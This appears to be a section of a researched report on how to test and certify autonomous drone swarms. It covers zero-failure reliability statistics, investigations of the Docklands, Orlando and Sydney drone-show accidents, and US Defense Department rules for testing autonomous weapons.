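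(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any failure rate above the limit would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the team rules out such rates with 95% confidence. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that such a probability requires a starting belief about the rate.

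For more than about 30 runs, the limit is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean independent runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 140 | 2.1% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

### 140 runs or six flights?

Two rows of the table could describe the same experiment. Phillips and colleagues' paper describes the 140 tests in one place as flights by individual vehicles, including six flights by the whole swarm, and in another as deliberate attempts to force a collision. The limit is 2.1% if all 140 are independent, but 39% if only the six swarm flights are. Because the count is unclear, both figures illustrate the method but do not establish how reliable the monitor is.

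Drones in one flight share the same wind, software and radio channel. If nothing nearby interferes with the radios, all eight drones benefit, and another flight ten minutes later probably will too. The team also changed the software between its two phases of flights. If three of the six swarm flights used each version, the limit for either version alone would be 63%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures cluster. A failure can corrupt a program's memory and make the next run fail too, or the conditions that trigger a fault can persist for several runs. Their model adds a second number, λ, the chance that one failure is followed by another. The chance of a clean record becomes:

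(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p ÷ (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

The second bracket is the chance that a success follows a success. Setting the whole expression to 0.05 gives these limits for 140 clean runs:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Same as after a success (independent runs) | 2.1% |
| 50% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 100% | 95% |

In the last row, every run repeats the first result, so 140 runs provide no more evidence than one. A clean record contains no failures, so the team cannot use it to measure how strongly failures cluster. Spreading the runs over different days and sites makes it more plausible that their results are independent.

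Salako and Zhao also found that a longer clean record can eventually reduce the confidence an assessor can justify. In their example, the assessor starts 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 10,000. But a system that fails once in 100,000 runs has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing a million independent runs without failing. After a million clean runs, the assessor should therefore suspect that the test cases were all easy or that the equipment missed some failures. This problem does not arise if the assessor has good reason to think the software might contain no faults, since such software could complete any number of runs without failing.

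### Three million clean runs

To support a failure rate below one in a million, a team needs about three million clean runs. At ten minutes each, that is 57 years of continuous flying. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 million, even if the team left the software unchanged.

Some systems have far stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. The average wait for its first failure would be about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Ruling out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence would take about three times as long, with no failures.

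Developers who fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement still face the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend of this kind to data from an earlier experiment. For one program, it predicted that reaching the target would require removing 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate parts can greatly underestimate how often they fail together. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails only when at least two fail together. If the versions failed independently, the system would fail about three times in 100 million hours. If two of them actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, the calculated rate is more than 300 times too low, and a year of testing will probably not reveal the error. A swarm developer would make a similar mistake by multiplying the failure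 rates of eight drones that run the same software.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an observer with no earlier evidence sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one is only even. To claim a million hours without a failure after testing for 1,000, the observer essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

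Not every swarm needs such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so other safety mechanisms had to provide the remaining protection. Supporting that figure takes about 30,000 clean runs, or 208 days of back-to-back ten-minute flights.

### Starting from earlier evidence

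Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the number of test runs needed by using evidence from before the test. Bayesian methods start with a belief about the failure rate and update it with the results. They normally require a probability for every possible rate, which few engineers could justify. Zhao and colleagues ask only for a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million". They then use whichever full set of beliefs consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the final claim.

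After n clean runs, the result is:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is the initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, and p is the limit the team wants to claim. In the worst case, all the remaining doubt sits just above p, where clean runs are least effective at ruling it out. With ε at 1 in 10 million and p at 1 in a million, the formula gives:

| Initial confidence | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
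|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | None |

The savings come entirely from the initial belief, so that belief needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulations, verification of simple safety subsystems, and the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has met its target n times out of n, the expected chance of meeting it again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successful swarms would therefore give the next one an expected 90% chance of meeting the target. But the developer would have to know that each of the eight failed less than once in 10 million runs, which is even harder to establish than the claim about the new swarm.

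The method is more useful for modest targets, and it can also help operators introduce a system gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator starts with limited use and relies on safe operation to justify the next stage. A swarm might first fly over empty water, then over farmland.

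All these calculations assume that test conditions match those in use, that the system does not change, and that no adversary is choosing actions in response to it. All three assumptions can fail when a swarm faces an opponent.

### New jamming methods

Salako and Zhao note that each test case must be as likely in testing as it is in service. A covering array breaks this rule by design, because it includes rare combinations as often as common ones. If a swarm passes all 45 runs of the three-way set, the formula gives a limit of 6.4%, but that limit does not apply to ordinary missions, which have a different mix of conditions.

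Even a representative sample can become outdated. Suppose a swarm completes 1,000 clean runs, which gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate. An opponent then introduces a jamming method that affects one mission in ten and causes half of those to fail. The failure rate is now at least 5%, even though the 0.3% limit was correct for the earlier conditions.

The old runs may still have some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that operates in a city in winter and then in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. Under the paper's other assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 clean summer ones.

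The same reasoning is hard to apply to a new jamming method. An opponent has probably adopted it because the old methods were not working well enough, so the team has little reason to believe conditions are no worse.

### Software updates

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests must use the software version that the reliability claim covers. Under that rule, every update resets the count of clean runs. A team that flies 30 runs a night and updates its software every ten nights never has more than 300 clean runs for one version, so its upper limit on the failure rate never falls below 1%.

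Even a one-line fix can have large effects. Littlewood and Strigini call the potential increase in unreliability from a bad fix "unbounded". They also found diminishing returns from continued testing and fixing in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them usually helps less.

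A team could keep some of the earlier evidence if it can justify believing that the new version is no worse than the old one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* lists several extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that do this. The belief is easier to justify when the update affects one isolated part than when the team retrains a neural network.

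Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the overall failure rate might stay roughly constant if updates don't change a simple safety subsystem that catches most failures. But an update may create different dangers. If it makes a swarm fly closer together, for example, an unchanged collision monitor has less time to act.

### An opponent who looks for the untested case

An average failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs:

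average failure rate = sum of (frequency of each condition × chance of failure in that condition)

An opponent can make some conditions more common in use than they were in testing. In the earlier example with four factors, the drones collide only when packet loss, delay, wind and satellite navigation are all at their worst. If each factor's three levels are equally likely, that happens in one run out of 81, or 1.2%. A swarm with this flaw has about an 18% chance of completing 140 random runs without a collision.

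Suppose an opponent can push packet loss, delay and navigation to their worst levels but cannot control the wind. The swarm then fails whenever the wind is strong, which is one mission in three. If the opponent waits for a windy day, the swarm fails every time. The software is the same in all three cases, so the 1.2% failure rate is a poor guide to how it will perform under attack.

Rare faults are a particular problem. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. An opponent who finds what triggers such a fault could trigger it repeatedly.

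A worst-case claim is that nothing the opponent can do will raise the failure rate above a certain limit. To make this claim, the team first has to define what the opponent can do, including the number, power and position of its transmitters, its knowledge of the software and its time to prepare. The team can still weight natural conditions such as wind by how often they occur, unless the opponent can choose when to attack.

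The team then needs evidence about every permitted action. It would need about 24,000 clean runs, or 168 days of continuous flying, to support a separate 1% limit for each of the 81 combinations. Those runs would still not cover values between the three levels. A proof could cover the whole range if its model is accurate. Testing only the most severe attack is not enough if a milder one can be more dangerous, as in the earlier oscillation example.

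The team could also count attackers instead of flights. Suppose ten independent red teams each have a month to defeat the swarm, and all ten fail. The zero-failure formula gives a limit of 26% on the chance that another team with similar skills and resources would succeed. This is a weak result for a lot of work, and teams with the same training may all miss the same weakness. But this test measures resistance to people who are looking for untested cases, which thousands of flights against a fixed jammer do not.

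### Claims a team can still support

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) advises developers to make explicit claims, because no system is dependable under all conditions. After 300 clean and reasonably independent flights, a team might claim with 95% confidence that this software version has a failure rate below 1% at up to 40% packet loss, in winds of up to 12 metres per second and against three specified types of jammer. The flights would need to sample those conditions in the same proportions as in service. The claim would not cover stronger winds or a fourth type of jammer.

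Comparing two versions of a controller often takes far fewer runs than proving that either is safe. Suppose a team runs both versions through the same 1,000 simulated missions. Both fail in five missions, only the old version fails in 25, and only the new one fails in seven. If the versions were equally reliable and the missions independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about once in 500 such comparisons. Simulator errors that affect both versions equally also distort the comparison less than they distort an estimate of either version's failure rate. The team should still investigate the seven new failures, because an opponent might be able to cause them deliberately.

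A failure supports a stronger conclusion than a clean run. If two drones collide in flight and the team can reproduce the collision, they know that version of the controller can fail in those conditions, even if the other runs weren't independent or representative. A collision in simulation must be checked on real equipment before it supports the same conclusion, because the simulator may be wrong.

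## What has gone wrong in trials and in public use?

The best-documented swarm accidents happened at drone light shows. Light-show drones fly pre-programmed paths without a swarm controller, but like swarms that steer themselves, they have radio networks, satellite navigation, abort commands and human supervisors. The accidents mostly involved these shared parts.

### Melbourne Docklands, July 2023

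On 14 July 2023, the Australian Traffic Network, a company that ran light shows, launched 500 drones beside Victoria Harbour in Melbourne and lost 427 of them in the water. Two years later, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*. According to the report, the drones weighed 725 grams, flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another, so they stayed apart only if each was in the right place at the right time.

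The crew had checked the radio and navigation conditions fairly thoroughly. They had planned to fly the show with ten drones the night before, mainly to look for interference, but the wind was well above the drones' limit of 8 metres per second, so they cut the test to a short hover at 10 metres. They found little interference, but the hover could not test how the drones would cope at the show's maximum height, which was eventually 126 metres. Eight minutes before the launch, every drone was receiving at least 23 satellites and had an accurate position. The pilot confirmed that the show program had reached all 500 drones.

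The wind check was much weaker. A checklist called for the pilot to measure the wind every five minutes during the last half hour "if the pilot has capacity", but did not specify where. The ground station's recording has only one reading from that half hour, 7 metres per second at ground level, 13 minutes before the launch. The pilot asked what the wind would be like at show height, and the copilot answered that they only had to get the show off the ground and over the dock. The forecast for an airport about 11 kilometres away included gusts of 28 knots, or about 14 metres per second.

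The company's wind plan allowed the pilot to send up a single drone to test conditions in the show area. But the plan was an attachment to the event paperwork, the checklists did not mention it, and the pilot did not know about the option.

The pilot was also short of time. A boat's mast stood in the drones' path, and the pilot had never used the software function for moving a show. Moving it took 18 of the last 30 minutes, including a wait for a colleague to call back. The ATSB estimated that someone familiar with the process and the site could have done it in about five minutes. The harbour authority had closed the water for only 15 minutes, the client wanted an answer, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. The pilot was in command of the flight, but the copilot was the company's chief pilot, and therefore the pilot's superior, and kept saying that conditions were suitable.

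The last item on the flight checklist was a question about how confident the pilot was, and the pilot answered "terrified". The copilot said the wind had died down, and the pilot launched the show about a minute later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot commands the launch, and a ten-second countdown starts |
| 18:30:42 | The copilot notices more than 50 out-of-position errors |
| 18:31:05 | The pilot warns people nearby that drones might fall on them |
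| 18:31:11 | The drones automatically start moving towards the show area |
| 18:31:33 | The pilot sees drones at the top falling into one another |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot tries to make the drones hold position, but has not selected any, so the command fails |
| 18:31:48 | A second hold command works, and the first autopilot failure appears on the screen |
| 18:32:24 | The pilot tells the copilot to shut down a drone that has flown away |
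| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |
| 18:40:11 | The last working drone returns |

Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, the ground station showed errors on 45 drones, and another 78 were out of position within the next 30 seconds. About a quarter of the swarm therefore had problems before it left the launch area.

The software raised this error when a drone was more than 0.8 metres from its target. If two neighbours 1.5 metres apart each drift that far towards the other, they collide. The software coloured these errors blue, which meant the pilot only had to monitor them and step in if a drone kept drifting. That is reasonable for one drone, but when 123 drones drift at once, the drift probably has a common cause, and the instructions treated each drone separately.

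The cause was the wind, which was shown on the same screen. The software estimated wind speed from how far the drones tilted, how hard their motors worked and how far they were from their planned positions. The estimate was 9.9 metres per second about 20 seconds after the launch command and peaked at 18.5 as the drones moved into the show area. Air resistance grows with the square of wind speed, so at the peak the wind pushed about five times as hard as it would have at the limit.

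The software gave no alert, and neither pilot knew that the wind display existed. It had been added a few months earlier in a new software version, and the company gave no formal training on that version. A version check would not have revealed that the pilots were unaware of this important feature, because the ground station had the right software. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had seen the reading.

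The drones received the hold command but could not hold position. According to the manufacturer, Damoda, their motors could not provide enough lift in that wind, so they sank while trying to stay in place. Most still appeared on the screen as holding position when the ground station lost contact with them, because the screen displayed each drone's mode, not whether it was staying in place. Tests of an abort command therefore need to measure where the drones go as well as whether they acknowledge the command.

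The other fallbacks were not much better. Calling the whole swarm home would probably have caused many collisions, and landing immediately would have put the drones in the harbour.

The ATSB attributes the drone losses to wind and does not list the lost connections as a cause. The connections were lost more than a minute after the drones began to move into the stronger wind. But Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay*, a news report about a later accident, describes the Melbourne drones as lost "after connection issues". Anyone with only a log of the radio links could easily draw the same conclusion.

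The investigators also considered an attack. They ruled out spoofing because the positions on the ground station's map matched security camera footage. The errors were further evidence against spoofing, because a spoofed drone usually reports that it is on course. The investigators also found no commands except those from the pilot or the drones' own logic.

The ATSB considered it highly likely that a single test drone would have met the same wind and revealed that the show was unsafe. The operator now flies one before each show and has added several points during the launch at which the pilot can stop. The swarm hovered over the launch site before moving off, so requiring a second command before it left would have given the pilot a chance to react. Some drones might still have been lost if the pilot had stopped there, because the wind was already above the limit, and people were standing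 nearby.

ATSB recommended that Damoda add a wind alert. Damoda replied that this was technically possible and that it was considering it.

The wind could also have made the safety distance, the last protection for bystanders, too short. The company calculated that distance by assuming that the wind stayed within the limit. For a show at 120 metres, the required distance was 70 metres, but the pilot left only about 47 to 54 metres between the drones' boundary and a public jetty. The ATSB calculated that at twice the wind limit, the safe distance would have been more than 100 metres. A swarm controller with collision avoidance might have prevented some of the early collisions at Docklands, but it could not have kept drones in the air once they were sinking with their motors at full power.

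### Orlando, December 2024

On 21 December 2024, a drone from a holiday show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery. The sky was clear and the wind was light, at about 3 metres per second.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes the preparations for a drone show. The operator, Sky Elements, laid out 500 drones and checked that all the show computers had the same, updated programming. About five drones would not accept the launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi and then restarted the whole fleet. Every drone then showed green except two, which the crew removed.

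Those green indicators were misleading. The crew had not sent the launch file containing the final flight paths, and the whole show was rotated by 7 degrees. This rotation moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres, but may be hard to notice on a screen. The NTSB's preliminary report does not link the missing file to the restart.

The drones did not rise in even layers as they should have. When they lit up and moved to form the first picture, they changed position and height, and some collided. Many fell, and one flew towards the audience.

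NTSB published its final report in September 2026. According to FOX 35 Orlando's account of it, *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the drone that hit the boy was in the air for less than a minute. It climbed to about 42 metres, hovered briefly, then descended after its systems detected an impact. It reached up to 30 metres per second before it crossed the geofence, a virtual boundary in the flight software. Its last recorded speed was about 20 metres per second.

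The pilot could see the falling drones and was receiving data from the rest of the fleet. He lost control of 43 but let the show continue, because he judged that pausing it and recovering the airborne drones would be more dangerous. The remaining drones finished the show and landed. His decision may have been right given his options, but he had no way to stop the show safely, in his judgment. A rehearsed procedure for aborting a show with a partly damaged swarm might have given him one.

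The NTSB found that the flight area was 18 metres out of place, which brought the drones closer to the spectators. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) reports that someone had entered the wrong centre point in the software, and that the NTSB blamed configuration errors and poor oversight. The pilot had also failed to update the geofence, which, according to the preliminary report, was set to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre.

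If a geofence is in the wrong place, a dangerous position can look acceptable because every drone checks its position against the same wrong line. Even a correctly placed fence cannot stop a fast drone instantly. At 30 metres per second, a drone covers 18 metres in 0.6 seconds. The Docklands drones would shut down their motors if they stayed outside the fence, but a drone keeps moving after its motors stop. The safety of people beyond the fence therefore depends on how much empty space separates them from it.

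Two simple checks might have caught the Orlando errors. Comparing the launch file on each drone with the approved one would have exposed the missing file. To check the geofence, someone could have carried a drone to the front of the audience area and looked at its position on the ground station's map. The second check does not require knowing which setting is wrong.

Sky Elements said its crew had not followed company procedures that night. It now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent verification of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. The pilot, who had worked on about 300 shows, told investigators that another 5 to 10 minutes and one more run through the checklist might have changed the outcome.

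### Sydney Harbour, May 2026

Much less is known about the loss of 89 drones at the Vivid Sydney festival on 25 May 2026. Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video* quotes the operator, Skymagic, as saying it had tested the drones, rehearsed the show and done pre-flight checks. It is not publicly known whether those tests included losing radio contact or accurate positioning during flight.

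The show normally used up to 1,000 drones. A harbour worker quoted by Republic World said that everything seemed normal until shortly after the first image, when drones began to fall on the southern side of the bay. Skymagic said that an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after take-off had made some drones' positions less accurate, so they landed automatically. The pilots stopped the rest of the fleet in the air to assess the situation, then sent the unaffected drones home. Man of Many's *RIP to the 89 Vivid Drones That Plunged Into Sydney Harbour* cites an online commenter who claimed to have seen the drones freeze for several minutes before they tried to return.

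Of the 89 drones, 83 fell into the water and six onto the boardwalk, according to DroneXL (2026). Nobody was hurt.

Skymagic's explanation could describe several faults. Another transmitter might have interfered with the show's radio network, the network's own equipment might have changed channel, or the drones might have had trouble receiving satellite signals. A radio fault can also make drones' position estimates less accurate. The Docklands drones received corrections over their network that reduced their position errors from several metres to centimetres. Without those corrections, drones 1.5 metres apart could not reliably avoid one another. If the Sydney drones worked in a similar way, landing at once may have been the safest response, at least over an empty stretch of water.

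Witnesses and organisers disagree about whether that area was empty. One worker said the drones looked well outside their flying zone and one drone fell within metres of people he was with. Skymagic said no drone had crossed the safety boundary, and the festival said that, as far as it knew, none had landed outside the exclusion zone. These accounts could be compatible if the workers were standing inside the zone or close to its edge. The drones' position logs should help settle the question if the positions were recorded accurately.

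The head of the state tourism agency said there had been no deliberate interference. Skymagic's head of operations also believed there was no foul play, but said the company was still investigating all possibilities.

ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and classified the accident partly as a data-link problem. In late May, it was collecting interviews, video and flight data and expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026. Until it reports, nobody outside the investigation can say with much confidence which check would have worked. If Skymagic is right that the change came after take-off, a pre-launch scan for interference would have missed it. A more useful test would be to degrade the position data of some drones during a rehearsal over a closed site, then record where each one lands and whether the others stay clear.

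### Drone boats and the Alaska trial

In US Navy tests in the summer of 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it. In a separate incident, a boat capsized while towing. Reuters' sources blamed software failures, human error and breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

The public record does not show which checks the boats had passed, what operators saw on their screens or how each incident unfolded minute by minute. Press sources are also weaker evidence than a published investigation, because outsiders cannot compare their explanations with the boats' data.

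Their explanation does resemble the first Golden Horde test, in which two bombs chose new targets but their navigation systems never received the commands. In both cases, two pieces of software had to work together, so testing each one alone would not have been enough. A team could connect the autonomy software to the boat's real control system on a bench, interrupt the messages between them and check what the engine does.

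The collision also suggests testing how any swarm's controller handles a boat that stalls and goes silent. If the boat was travelling at 10 metres per second, a controller that projects it forward from its last report would place it 50 metres ahead of its real position after five seconds. No public evidence shows that this caused the Navy collision, but a team could check for the problem by stopping one simulated boat in the path of a real one. Towing and recovery need tests too, including a check that the autonomy software cannot start the engine of a boat that people are handling.

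The Defense Innovation Unit's 2025 trial in Alaska is closer to the conditions a military swarm would face, because it involved deliberate jamming. Most of the jammers were old, so a failure would be more useful evidence than a success. An opponent with newer jammers could probably exploit any weakness the old ones exposed. The trial would provide evidence about swarms only if the drones had to coordinate while jammed.

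### Comparing the accidents

The three light shows allow a closer comparison than the military tests, although the Sydney entries below come from the operator and the press.

| Show | Drones lost | Earliest reported sign of trouble | Response to the trouble | Outcome for the other drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docklands | 427 of 500 | Drones out of position seconds after take-off | Hold position, then recover drones individually | 73 stayed out of the water |
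| Orlando | 43 of 498 | Uneven layers at take-off | Continue the show | Finished and landed |
| Sydney | 89 of up to 1,000 | Drones falling after the first image | Hold position, then return home | Landed safely, according to Skymagic |

At Docklands and Orlando, the crews could see that something was wrong before the worst collisions. Neither investigation describes a rule that would have made them stop at that point. A company could set one in advance, such as keeping the swarm over the launch site if more than 5% of the drones are out of position. At Docklands, 5% was 25 drones, and 45 were out of position at the first count. The company would have to base the threshold on data from ordinary flights, so that harmless gusts did not stop every show.

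The same fallback, holding position, gave the Sydney pilots time to think, according to Skymagic, but most of the Docklands drones were physically unable to do it. A team that had tested the hold command only in light wind would have had good evidence that it would work in Sydney but no evidence that it would work at Docklands.

The failures at Docklands and Orlando involved wind, a missing file, wrong settings and people under time pressure. None of the known causes required an opponent or an especially clever controller. A test drone or a second person checking the settings might have caught these problems, but advanced searches for spoofing attacks would not have. Developers would therefore be wrong to treat ordinary checks as a formality before the serious tests.

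Past success may have contributed to the Docklands accident. The pilot had completed more than 30 shows without an incident, and the operator had never cancelled one because of wind. The operator's review listed the pilot's confidence in the fleet among the factors behind the accident. Thirty independent runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%, and shows in acceptable wind provide little evidence of what happens above the wind limit.

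These cases do not show how often swarms fail under attack. No opponent caused the Docklands or Orlando accidents, officials have ruled one out in Sydney, and Reuters' sources did not blame one for the Navy incidents. Counting the lost drones also does not show how much worse an opponent would make things. The 427 losses at Docklands came from one decision to launch on a gusty evening, so they are much closer to a single failure than to 427 separate ones.

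The cases do not give a failure rate for ordinary use either. Public reports of light shows overrepresent failures, because thousands of people can watch a show fail and an injury brings in investigators, while a successful show rarely makes the news outside its city. Military tests often have the opposite bias, because the organisers can keep a failure secret and announce a success. Three accidents would mean one failure per 100 shows if there had been 300 shows, but one per 10,000 if there had been 30,000. Estimating the rate would require counting the shows that went well and the near misses that crews never reported.

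## Who decides that a swarm has passed, and against what standard?

At Docklands, a pilot had to decide whether to launch while a client waited and a superior kept saying that conditions were suitable. The US military tries to shield its decisions from such pressure by separating the people who build a weapon from the people who test and approve it.

Developer tests are quick and frequent, but the company runs them itself and chooses the conditions. In independent developmental tests, government engineers check the design and look for its limits. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the system on a realistic mission while other people play the enemy. A swarm could pass every engineering test and still fail an operational test, for example because its operators cannot tell from the screen which drones have lost contact.

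| Stage | Who does the work | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | The company that built the swarm | The company reports its results to the government's programme manager |
| Independent developmental tests | Government test engineers | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the test strategy for the largest programmes under oversight and advises on the others |
| Operational tests | A military test agency outside the programme, with ordinary troops | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the plan for programmes under that office's oversight |
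| Decision to field | Officials review the results | The official responsible for the purchase, plus three senior officials for some autonomous weapons |

Testers report what they found, and another official decides whether the weapon has passed. US law bars a major programme from full production until it has completed operational testing and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has reported on the results, but production can be approved even if the report is critical. A swarm of cheap drones may cost too little to count as a major programme.

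### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its rules depend on what a swarm carries and who picks the targets, so the same controller could fall into any row of this table.

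| Eight drones that... | Does the directive apply? | Is a senior review necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Carry only cameras | No | No |
| Can attack only the four trucks an operator picked out | Yes | No |
| Intercept drones attacking a crewed base, with an operator able to stop them | Yes | No |
| Find and attack any tank in an area | Yes | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

A weapon in the last row of the table needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve it before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must also approve it before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the testing rules, which apply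 to every armed swarm in the table.

The directive requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries using realistic countermeasures. It lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. Testers must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, which for a swarm would include one drone's false position causing another to crash. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. A jammed swarm may be unable to reach an operator, so it has to be able to stop by itself.

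The directive does not define "sufficient confidence" with a number, so the officials who sign could accept 30 clean flights or require 300. It also does not specify how adaptive the adversary must be. A jammer that moves once between flights would be a very different test from a skilled team with a month to study the swarm.

A modified weapon needs a new review by senior officials if its algorithms, or the countermeasures it is likely to face, differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval. If only the opponent changes, the military service that owns the weapon must monitor whether it needs more testing.

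Outsiders have little evidence of how strictly officials apply any of this. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). By June 2026, the department had still disclosed little about how it applied the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

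### What the operational test manual adds

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more detailed instructions for operational tests of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developer never sees and that shares no examples with the training data. The set should include unfamiliar conditions and wrong inputs. Testers must also test the AI as part of the whole system, describe any emergent behaviour, and continue testing after the system enters service.

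For a swarm, the hidden data might be 20 jamming patterns. A developer who learned them in advance could tune the lost-link rule to those 20 and improve the score without making the swarm any better against other patterns. The same thing happens more slowly if testers describe each failure to the developer and then reuse the pattern, so testers have to keep adding new patterns to the hidden set. The manual recommends planning for this.

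It also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or generative AI, because test procedures for them are not mature enough. Many learned swarm controllers use reinforcement learning, and the commanders in Ullah and colleagues' experiment were language models. The directive's general duty to test would still apply to an armed swarm with such a controller, but the detailed procedures would not.

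### Were the rules changed in 2026?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. It is unclear whether the department has since finished it, and the 2023 version appears to be the latest public version.

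The memorandum does not mention the manual, and no revision of the manual appears to be public. But the memorandum ordered officials to submit standard methods for testing national security AI by 3 October, for review before any publication. Those methods could eventually fill the gap on reinforcement learning.

Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order to warn against compressing the tests. He worried that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing American troops or local civilians, so that the host country would restrict US access to its bases. An adversary with that aim would need to cause only one well-chosen failure, without defeating the swarm.

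### An assurance case for a jammed swarm

An assurance case sets out why someone should believe a claim about a system. It consists of the claim, the argument for it, the evidence for each step, and the assumptions the argument depends on. Test reports alone provide the evidence but often leave the claim, argument and assumptions unstated.

Suppose the claim is that a swarm of eight drones stays inside its boundary when its mesh network is jammed. The drones fly at up to 10 metres per second, and each is meant to brake and land if it loses contact.

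| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every drone has the correct boundary | File hashes match the approved list, and a drone carried along the line shows up in the right place on the map | Nobody changes the file before take-off |
| 2. While the mesh works, every drone stays at least 40 metres inside the line by its own reckoning | Flight logs and an independent tracker | Positions are accurate to within 3 metres |
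| 3. A drone that loses the mesh starts braking within 2 seconds and stops 10 metres later | 45 flights with jamming emulated in software | The brakes work as well in the strongest permitted wind |
| 4. The drone therefore stops before the line | 20 metres before braking + 10 metres of braking + 3 metres of position error = 33 metres | The first three steps are correct |
| **5. The drones will respond to an opponent's jamming as they did to the emulated jamming** | One night of open-air jamming | **Untested conditions enter here** |

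The first four steps cover the drones and conditions the team tested. Step 5 extends the result to an opponent whose equipment and plans the team can only estimate. Suppose the opponent's jammer also blocks satellite navigation, and a drone has been relying on its motion sensors for a minute when it loses the mesh. With the small sensor error from an earlier example, its position could be wrong by 18 metres instead of 3. The drone might then need 48 metres to stop, which would put it 8 metres over the line, even though the record of all 45 flights is accurate.

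The main options for a reviewer who doubts step 5 are to require flights with both signals blocked or to narrow the claim to jamming that affects only the mesh. Narrowing the claim is much cheaper, but a commander then has to notice the condition and find out what the enemy's jammers can do.

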